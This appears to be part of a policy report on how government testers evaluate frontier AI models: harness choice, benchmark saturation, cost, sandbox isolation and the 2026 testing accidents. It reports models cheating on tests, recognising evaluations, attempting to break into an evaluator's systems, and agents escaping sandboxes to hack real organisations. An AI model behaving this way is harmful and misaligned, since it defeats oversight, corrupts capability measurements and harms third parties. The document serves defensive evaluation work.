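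The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation while keeping its useful content. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

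| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The model scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, and ARC Prize found them about 3.7 times faster overall. A surge team using the wrong harness could therefore lose time and money as well as accuracy.

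OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which investigates GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about one-sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra also support this explanation.

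These are puzzle games, so the effect may be smaller in other tests. It should matter most in long tasks where a model has to remember what it has tried, and an attack on a company network is fairly similar to that.

The two harnesses also caused confusion in the press. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which TNW had itself published. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on that harness. GPT-6 Astra was still far ahead, but the mistaken comparison made its score look almost 13 times as high instead of eight. Government testers could easily make the same mistake by comparing an old model's stored score with a score obtained by following the developer's latest recommendations for a new model.

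### What to fix and what to leave open

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features made for it. Ministers need both results to know how much more capable the new model is than the last one and how much damage a skilled user could do with it.

This suggests that the team should fix in advance whatever defines the question and the marking, along with one simple harness for comparisons. It should leave open the parts that depend on how the new model works.

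| Part of the evaluation | Fix in advance | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Wording, versions and correct answers | Extra tasks for unexpected abilities |
| Scoring | Rules and grading model | Corrections, if the team also rescores the old results |
| Harness | One plain version for all models | A second version with the developer's memory settings and better tools |
| Limits | Equal budgets for comparison runs | Larger budgets for finding the highest ability |
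| Logs | Format, software versions and raw requests | Extra measurements |

If the team has to choose, it should first run the comparison on a few tasks, then spend most of its remaining time on the second harness. A low comparison score can badly underestimate danger, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. If an older model is still available, running it with the second harness too will show how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the harness.

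A team that tries 20 harnesses and reports the best result may partly be reporting luck. TNW reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under new conditions until the score improves. Government testers have less reason than companies to want a high score, but they can still fool themselves. They can reduce the risk by adjusting the harness on practice tasks, running the chosen version on fresh ones, and stating how many versions they tried. When even one success is dangerous, such as a working attack on a type of control system that power stations actually use, the team should report it and the number of failed attempts, however many there were.

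### When everyone shares the same faults

If most institutes use Inspect, a mistake in it can affect all of them. Two governments might test a model separately and be reassured by getting the same low score, when both had used the same faulty scorer.

In September 2025, six staff members at UK AISI and two at CAISI reported such faults to Arcadia Impact in detailed feedback on Inspect Evals. The problems included crashes, badly configured tools, and undetected cheating by models. Changes in outside software could also break a test or alter its behavior without anyone noticing. Arcadia was asking for money, which gave it a reason to stress the difficulties, but it was also admitting faults in its own product. The complaints concerned the collection of tests more than the core of Inspect, so a government can adopt the framework and still be selective about the tests.

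People usually defend shared software by pointing out that anyone can examine open code. Inspect's common log format also helps, because an institute that doubts a result can open another's log and follow each command to the final score. The ARC-AGI-3 case supports this argument, because ARC Prize had published its harness and records of play, and the model's developer worked out why the scores were so low. But the developer was looking for faults because it wanted a higher score. Developers have much less reason to search for faults that make their models look stronger or safer than they are.

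People also need time to check the code. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact had funding for 1.2 full-time-equivalent staff and less than two-thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on time. Important users sometimes sent it requests that needed an answer within about 24 hours. Private donors gave it the $50,000 it asked for to get through the next three months. That is less than a thousandth of what IFP thinks CAISI needs each year, so governments could support this work cheaply.

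Since 8 May 2026, new tests have stayed in their authors' own repositories, and Inspect Evals only lists them. An update to one test can no longer break another, and each listing points to a fixed version. However, the maintainers check tests less before listing them, which leaves more of the checking to users. Generality Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the collection, asks people who find a fault to upload their logs. An institute can do that for a public test but not for a secret one, so it needs its own staff to find errors in its most sensitive evaluations.

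Separate frameworks would also have faults, but fewer people would be looking for them, and institutes would find it harder to exchange tests and staff. A government is better off sharing Inspect and checking its most important results in another way. For a finding that could lead to emergency measures, two people can score a sample of transcripts by hand, and a partner institute can repeat a few tasks with its own solver and scorer. If the partner also uses its own adapter, it has a good chance of catching an error like the lost reasoning in ARC-AGI-3, which would otherwise lead every government using Inspect to underestimate a capable model.

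## Keeping tests that a much stronger model will not exhaust

If a new model passes every test, the results give ministers little to act on, even if the framework has no faults. A perfect score shows that the model can do at least what the hardest task requires, but not how much more it can do. The formula CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives no finite estimate of ability, θ, for a model that fails no task, because a higher value always fits the results slightly better.

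In 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model that passes all five long tasks once could still have a true success rate of only 55% on similar tasks, because a model with that rate would pass all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Passing them also wouldn't show how the model handles a task that takes a person a month.

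Near a test's ceiling, the results also depend more on the statistical modelling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those for earlier models.

UK AISI had the same difficulty with its set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six of these tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI keeps the set usable by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit preserves the comparison with older models, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the newest ones can do.

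Models have exhausted mathematics tests just as quickly. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the set saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43 in between, but the corrections cannot explain most of a rise that large.

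A test suite can also become too easy to measure further improvement in some areas while remaining useful in others. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, which means avoiding detection, it scored 52% and the older model 51%. An average over both areas would have hidden that the first could no longer register a better model's improvement.

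### How long a suite lasts

The shelf life of a suite depends on how far its tasks exceed the best current model and how fast models improve. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, a suite whose tasks are *k* times as long as the best model's horizon lasts

T = d × log₂ k

months before a model can solve about half of it. With a doubling time of four months and tasks eight times as long, that is three doublings, or 12 months. The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, that human working time is a fair measure of difficulty, and that the new tasks resemble the ones behind the trend.

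The suite loses some of its margin while people are still building it. The table shows how much of an eightfold margin remains after five months, the time UK AISI needed to build Zero Energy.

| Doubling time | Basis | Total shelf life | Left after a five-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | UK AISI's estimate for hacking, November 2025 | 24 months | 19 months |
| 4.7 months | UK AISI's estimate for hacking, February 2026 | 14 months | 9 months |
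| 4 months | METR's results for software tasks | 12 months | 7 months |

A government that planned its hacking tests in November 2025 would have had to cut their expected life by ten months the following February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even February's faster trend. Zero Energy was beaten the first time it was used, so it had a shorter life than any listed in the table.

Smooth trends are a poor guide for surge planning, because a government calls in a surge evaluation team when a model departs from the trend. A fourfold jump uses up eight months of a test suite's useful life on the day the model arrives. To remain useful after such a jump with a factor of two to spare, a suite must always contain tasks eight times as long as the best model's horizon. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in six months, so if the government renews the suite that often, each new edition needs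 tasks about 23 times as long as the horizon at the time. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, that means tasks of roughly nine working weeks, and few governments could write many tasks that long.

The trend also differs between fields. METR (2026) notes that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a margin that is generous for one kind of task could be far too small for another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks, and that this gap is growing. If he is right, ministers should be careful about translating a time horizon into real-world danger. The tests would still not last any longer, because a suite of tidy, automatically scored tasks runs out as fast as models improve at that kind of task.

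They do suggest that messier tasks would last longer, and METR's experience supports this. It found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when software checked it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), described the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

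### The Last Ones and its cost

The history of UK AISI's simulated network The Last Ones shows how a hard test becomes easy. The model starts with access to a small company network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This requires it to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. UK AISI estimates the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

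The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Partial scores make the test useful before any model can finish it. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, but UK AISI could see that it got through an average of 16 steps, half the total.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. The next table shows results for it and two later models, along with results for Cooling Tower, a second simulated network with industrial control equipment.

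| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | None |
| A newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | No result given |

With only ten runs each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved. The original version's failure there was hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test did not measure what it could do with the industrial equipment. A test of a rare skill should offer a second starting point just before that skill is needed.

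The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes UK AISI as saying it has since built "a series of harder ranges". The institute also plans a new version of Zero Energy with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur.

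UK AISI's reports do not give the cost of The Last Ones. For a test of this kind, the time of five people working for five months on a network like Zero Energy would cost roughly $730,000, at the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes for a technical employee. Outside contractors would add to this. UK AISI credits the American security company SpecterOps with designing and building its ranges, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. A government without its own builders could start with the ready-made scenarios, though it should ask which AI companies have already used them.

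Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money. Ghanem says that few good ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. A convincing range needs operating systems, defensive tools, firewalls between its parts, and clues that fit together, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Programs that generate ranges automatically tend to lose this coherence, and ranges for training people often give the attacker too few choices.

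### Choosing what to keep in the suite

Public tests are cheap, and other institutes can repeat them. Hacking competitions also provide a free human baseline, because hundreds of people have already attempted the challenges. But Ghanem notes that players post their solutions online, so a model may find them there or have seen them in training. UK AISI commissioned its own challenges partly for this reason. A surge team needs public tests to check its set-up and compare its results with other people's. It also needs secret tests for the findings that ministers will act on, provided it can keep those tests from the developers.

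Keeping the answers secret may not be enough. The forum post *how to game the metr plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons lay between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could train a model on similar problems, even unintentionally, and noticeably raise its score. One reader replied that METR's conclusions also rest on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. This evidence supports the long-term trend much better than it supports the score of a single new model, which is what a surge team has to report.

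### Scoring, baselines and difficulty

Automatic scoring is fast and consistent, but it works only where software can recognise success. FrontierCyber, a test that Irregular spent six months building, extends it to attacks on real phones, databases and online services with their normal defences and no planted flaws. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how Irregular hides tripwires in the targets. For example, a web browser on a phone should not be able to see which other apps are installed, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably escaped the browser's restrictions, even if it never completes the attack. Human experts judge what the software cannot, and a scoring model assesses the transcripts using examples that experts have graded.

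Experts can also learn something without a scoring system. Ghanem recommends that specialists try out every new model systematically, for instance by playing an unsophisticated criminal who asks it for help, and pursue any answer that worries them. They can also give a model a hard task and see how many hints it needs. The results are only qualitative, but these methods are the fastest way to investigate an ability for which nobody has prepared a test. They are also an exception to the claim that outside experts achieve little without equipment, because they require little more than access to the model.

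Human baselines help officials understand a score, because a minister can grasp "it did three weeks of a specialist's work" more easily than "the model solved task 47". METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It thinks these times are probably too long, because the participants know less about each problem than someone who works on it every day. UK AISI has timed people on just over a third of its short hacking tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest.

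Human baselines become expensive as tasks get longer. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, a suite with an eightfold margin needs tasks of about 128 hours. If three people attempt each of 20 such tasks, the attempts take 7,680 hours, or more than four working years. At IFP's rate, that costs about $1.5 million, a tenth of CAISI's estimated operating budget. It would be cheaper to time people on a few of the long tasks and use expert estimates for the others, but the margins of error would be wider.

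The suite should also cover the whole range of difficulty. Easy tasks reveal a broken set-up, medium tasks let testers compare the new model with older ones, and the hardest tasks should be beyond any current model. For real targets without a known solution, testers must estimate the difficulty. Irregular rates each target beforehand as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite, using factors such as the strength of the defences, the number of steps an attack would need, and how many people have already searched the system for flaws. It then compares these ratings with what models achieve. Because an estimate can be wrong, it draws conclusions from the whole set and never from a single target.

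Real targets also change. A security update can suddenly make one harder, and publishing a secret flaw can make it trivial. Irregular therefore ties every result to a dated snapshot of the software, the rules and the scoring. A government that stores copies of its targets this way can give an older model exactly the same test months later.

### Biology and chemistry

Far more is public about hacking tests than about biological or chemical tests, partly because the latter could themselves help an attacker. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarizes UK AISI's December 2025 findings that some systems already outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of biological and chemical knowledge and could help laypeople with laboratory work that normally requires expertise.

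Knowledge tests can no longer rule out much. A surge team would learn more from asking a model to plan an experiment or find the error in a failed one, with specialists grading the answers against criteria they agreed in advance. These tasks still cannot show whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory. To test that, a government would have to arrange a laboratory, volunteers, harmless substitute materials and ethical approval before an emergency. For the first report to ministers, it would probably have to rely on the written tasks and say clearly what they leave out.

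### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Even widely used tests can contain many faulty tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, covering the 138 that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138, or about 82 problems, had checks that reject correct solutions, so a flawless programmer could lose up to 16 percentage points. Because the audit covered only problems that models often failed, it was unlikely to find checks that accept wrong answers. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of all its problems.

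As a basic check, each task's author should write a working solution and run it through the scorer before every evaluation, along with a few wrong answers that the scorer should reject. Someone else should then solve the task from the instructions alone, which is already part of collecting a human baseline. During the evaluation, the team should first inspect the tasks that every model fails.

An impossible task can also be dangerous. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a UK AISI task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service and used it to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. A security alert exposed the attempt, which UK AISI says might have worked against weaker defences.

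OpenAI's audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the test problems in training. A team can check for this by writing new versions of public problems, with different details but the same difficulty, and comparing the scores. A model that solves 90% of the originals but 60% of the new versions has probably memorised some answers. The team can also give the model the first half of a task and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the original wording, it has almost certainly seen the task, but it may have seen the task even if it doesn't.

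### Models that recognise a test or cheat

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR (2026) observed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model reasoned a good deal about the test environment. Simulated networks could make tests easy to recognise. Help Net Security notes that Zero Energy, for example, has no real users and none of the outdated software that accumulates in a real company.

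A team can search the transcripts for remarks about being tested and compare those runs with the rest. It can then remove the clues the model mentioned, run the task again and see whether the results change. This works best if the developer provides the model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did for METR. A model could still recognise a test without mentioning it, and METR worries that future models may learn to hide such signs. No current check can rule this out, so a reassuring result is less trustworthy if the model often mentions being tested.

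Cheating can distort a result even more. METR defines it as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, its trial submissions included hidden code that revealed the secret checks, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

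| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. This difference depends entirely on how cheating is scored. Counting cheating as failure may be too strict, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. It relied on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

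In UK AISI's study of cheating on cyber tasks, the share of runs in which models cheated ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the model that monitored the runs could have missed some cases. More capable models did not clearly cheat more, so a team cannot predict how often a model will cheat from its general ability. A team also cannot rely on asking the model afterwards, since the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

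METR's procedure is a better check. Software and language models flag suspicious runs, people look for others by hand, and several reviewers decide on each one. The team can then close the loophole and repeat the task. METR's results suggest doing this first for the longest tasks. The team should also publish the score under each scoring rule. If the model cheated by breaking into the scoring system, the team should report that separately, because it is evidence of hacking ability even when the model's answer does not count.

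METR could in theory finish the roughly 1,000 runs of an evaluation in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because people have to set up the model, repair tasks, restart runs and examine suspicious ones. Extra experts can help examine suspicious runs faster if they already know the tasks and the rules on cheating.

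## Sizing and isolating the computers that run the tests

A team can finish its runs in a day or two only if it has the money for them, enough sandboxes to run many at once, and permission to send the model enough text per minute. It can estimate all of this before an emergency. The cost comes from one multiplication:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

For example, a suite of 40 tasks with 10 attempts at each requires 400 runs. Developers charge different prices for input (the text a model reads) and output (the text it writes). If input costs $4 per million tokens, output costs $20, and 90% of the tokens are input, the average price is 0.9 × $4 + 0.1 × $20 = $5.60 per million tokens. These prices are illustrative, and a team should replace them with the developer's current ones.

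| | 5 million tokens per run | 100 million tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 2 billion | 40 billion |
| Cost | $11,200 | $224,000 |
| Tokens per minute needed to finish in two days | 0.7 million | 14 million |
| Time needed at a limit of 2 million tokens per minute | 17 hours | 14 days |

The last row assumes a rate limit, which is the developer's cap on how much text a customer may exchange with the model each minute. With the larger budget per run, this limit alone extends a two-day job to two weeks, regardless of how many experts the team has.

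Tokens per attempt is the hardest figure to estimate. UK AISI allows 2.5 million on its short hacking tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Long runs use so many because a harness usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 200-step run ends with a conversation of 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) ≈ 20 million. Doubling the run to 400 steps quadruples the total to about 80 million, unless the harness shortens the conversation.

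Developers often charge less for text that their systems have just processed, so the bill may be lower than the formula's estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, 400 such runs would cost about $67,000, compared with $164,000 at $5.60 per million. A team can improve its estimate by running a few of its longest tasks on an existing model and checking the bill.

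One set of runs is rarely enough. A team that tests the new model and an older one, each with both a plain harness and the developer's recommended harness, needs four sets. At 100 million tokens per run and the same prices, the four sets cost about $900,000, or 6% of the operating budget that IFP estimates for CAISI. A government can afford that in an emergency, but the team will lose time if nobody has approved the spending beforehand.

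A high rate limit does not make a single run faster. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a team with two days would have to start every run almost at once, and some would still finish late. The team's own computers can also slow it down. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect guide, explains that Inspect by default runs at most two sandboxes per processor at a time when using Docker, a common program for running sandboxes. A machine with 16 processors would run 32 at a time, and 400 runs of 15.4 hours each would take about eight days. Finishing in two days would require about 130 sandboxes at a time.

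The team can raise the limit, but AISI warns that overloading the machine leads to instability and failed evaluations. Starting every run at once is also risky, because if a fault interrupts the test, few runs will have finished and been logged.

### How many attempts to pay for

Ten attempts at a task leave a lot of uncertainty. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in three runs out of ten and a newer version in six. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit such a result. For a success rate p in n independent runs, its 95% limits are

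(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 9% |
| 12 of 40 | 18% to 45% |
| 24 of 40 | 45% to 74% |

The intervals for three and six successes out of ten overlap widely. With 40 attempts each and the same success rates, they barely overlap, but the runs cost four times as much.

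The rows with no successes matter most when ministers want reassurance. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of 28%. At that rate, an attacker who made four attempts would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.72⁴).

A team can save money by spreading its attempts unevenly across tasks. Suppose it makes three attempts at each of the 40 tasks and 30 more at each of the five that matter most for the decision. At 100 million tokens per run, these 270 runs cost about $151,000, compared with $224,000 for ten attempts at every task, and the five important tasks get 33 attempts each. The team should choose the five before it sees any results. Otherwise it may pick tasks on which the model did well by chance and overstate the model's ability.

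All of these intervals assume that the runs are independent, so keeping the runs apart protects the statistics as well as the outside world. If one agent can find what another has left behind, its success is partly the other's work, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula shows. This happened in two of the testing accidents of 2026.

### What the Sandboxing Toolkit isolates

UK AISI's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, dated 7 August 2025, is a set of free add-ons to Inspect, with advice on choosing between them. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands into it.

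The toolkit's guidance divides isolation into three parts. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from taking over the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls what the sandbox can connect to, including the internet. A team has to set each part separately, because a sandbox with strong host isolation can still have an open internet connection.

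METR runs its tests on Hawk, a platform it built on Inspect. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that Hawk treats the program that calls the model as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The keys to the model stay with the trusted program, so an agent that searches its sandbox will not find them. A surge team should also keep any other password or key out of the sandbox unless the task needs it.

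Some actions bypass the sandbox. In Inspect, only the work that a tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs there, and the rest of the tool's code runs alongside Inspect. Switching off the sandbox's network therefore has no effect on Inspect's web search tool. METR's *Isolation Levels* similarly warns about search and code tools that run on the developer's servers, and advises evaluators to treat enabling one as granting network access.

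Newcomers to Inspect could also easily give a test internet access by accident. When a team uses Docker without a full configuration file of its own, Inspect generates one that switches the network off. If the team writes its own file, that file replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker then allows outgoing internet connections by default unless the file disables them. Engineers building complicated hacking tests are the most likely to write their own files, and an accidental connection would be most dangerous in those tests.

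### Containers, clusters and virtual machines

The toolkit can run sandboxes with Docker, Kubernetes or Proxmox. Docker runs containers, which are separate compartments on one machine that share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Kubernetes manages containers across a cluster of machines and starts or stops them as demand changes. Proxmox runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers, each with its own operating system.

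| Choice | Strength | Weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker containers | Simple, and quick to start | All share one kernel | Writing and trying out tests |
| Containers in a Kubernetes cluster | Hundreds of runs at once | Ordinary containers on the same machine still share a kernel | Large sets of programming or science tasks |
| Virtual machines | Stronger isolation and complete operating systems | More memory and setting up | Simulated company networks and other high-risk tests |

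Moving from one machine to a cluster adds capacity but does not by itself strengthen host isolation. UK AISI warns users not to rely on a restricted account inside a container to hold back a hostile model, since a capable model may gain full control of its container. It has also published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break out of container sandboxes.

A hardened runtime is software that protects the machine's own kernel by putting an extra barrier between it and a container, without requiring full virtual machines. The two main kinds Hawk offers are gVisor, which gives the container a substitute kernel, and microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels.

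Stronger isolation can slow a test down. METR measured how quickly a simple loop could start programs in one kind of microVM. In the locked-down setting, where each start waits until the system has recorded it, the loop started about 35 programs per second, compared with about 410 in the open setting. Eight loops running at once started a total of 190 per second in the locked-down setting and 360 in the open one. With 64 loops, there was no difference between the settings.

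This delay hardly matters for most agent tasks, because the model takes much longer to generate its responses. If a 15-hour run starts 10,000 programs, the slower setting adds less than five minutes. A task that builds a large piece of software one step at a time could be slowed much more. The team should check its time limits in the sandbox it will use, because if they were set on a faster machine, the model could run out of time and appear less capable than it is.

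Hardened runtimes can also make a test less realistic. Some of Hawk's hardened runtimes cannot run older 32-bit programs, and web browsers may fail because they try to create their own sandbox. None of Hawk's hardened runtimes gives the container access to a graphics processor, so a task that trains a small AI model has to run in an ordinary container. In one of Hawk's network settings, an agent that scans a machine's ports (numbered entry points for connections) finds all of them open. That would invalidate a test of how well a model explores a network, and the model might detect that its environment was artificial.

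At its strictest level, Hawk will not start a test if it cannot apply one of that level's protections. This is safer than running without the protection, but a team may find out only when it tries to start the test. Other faults produce no error. For example, if the team forgets to allow a website that the task needs, the agent's connections fail and the model looks weaker than it is. METR recommends doing a small run first.

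The practical choice for a surge team is to keep ready both a cluster with hardened containers for most of the 400 runs and a smaller set of virtual machines for the simulated networks. UK AISI says it has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt the toolkit, so experts from those organisations may know how to use it.

### The testing accidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations. The last column shows the delay between the first known action against outsiders and the alert or review that exposed it.

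| Tester | Intended internet access | Configuration fault | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Off | The sandboxes could reach an internal service that was itself online | 10 days |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Off | A misunderstanding left the test machines online | About 3 to 4 months in the earliest case |
| UK AISI | On | Agents could connect almost anywhere, with no live monitoring | 3 days |

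OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service for installing software, which was connected to the internet. The agents got online through that service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

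OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the weakness was in the service connected to it. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed after repairs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that it missed several such warnings. On 9 July an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

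Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular had supplied the test environment, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about its internet connection. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so much of the time they treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one group of runs, models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

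Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so no reasonable number of trial runs would have revealed the problem through the models' behaviour. An engineer could have found it in minutes by trying to reach an outside address from inside each machine before the test started. The team should repeat this check after every change to the set-up, including changes by a supplier.

UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.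 Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong under these conditions (9 of 43), but this rate is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere because the 19 actions were not independent. Most came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and other things it had left online.

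UK AISI was already using virtual machines, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack the institute's own systems. Stronger host isolation would not have prevented this incident, and it would probably have done little in Anthropic's case, where the machines were connected to the internet. Both testers needed better network controls, which a surge team with limited time should check before spending weeks on a more secure type of sandbox.

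The tasks themselves contributed to two of the accidents. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the break-in. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. UK AISI cautions that this is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with all the instructions they needed. A team can still lower the risk by letting the model report that it is stuck and by ending runs that have stopped making progress.

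### Does a closed network make the test too easy to fail?

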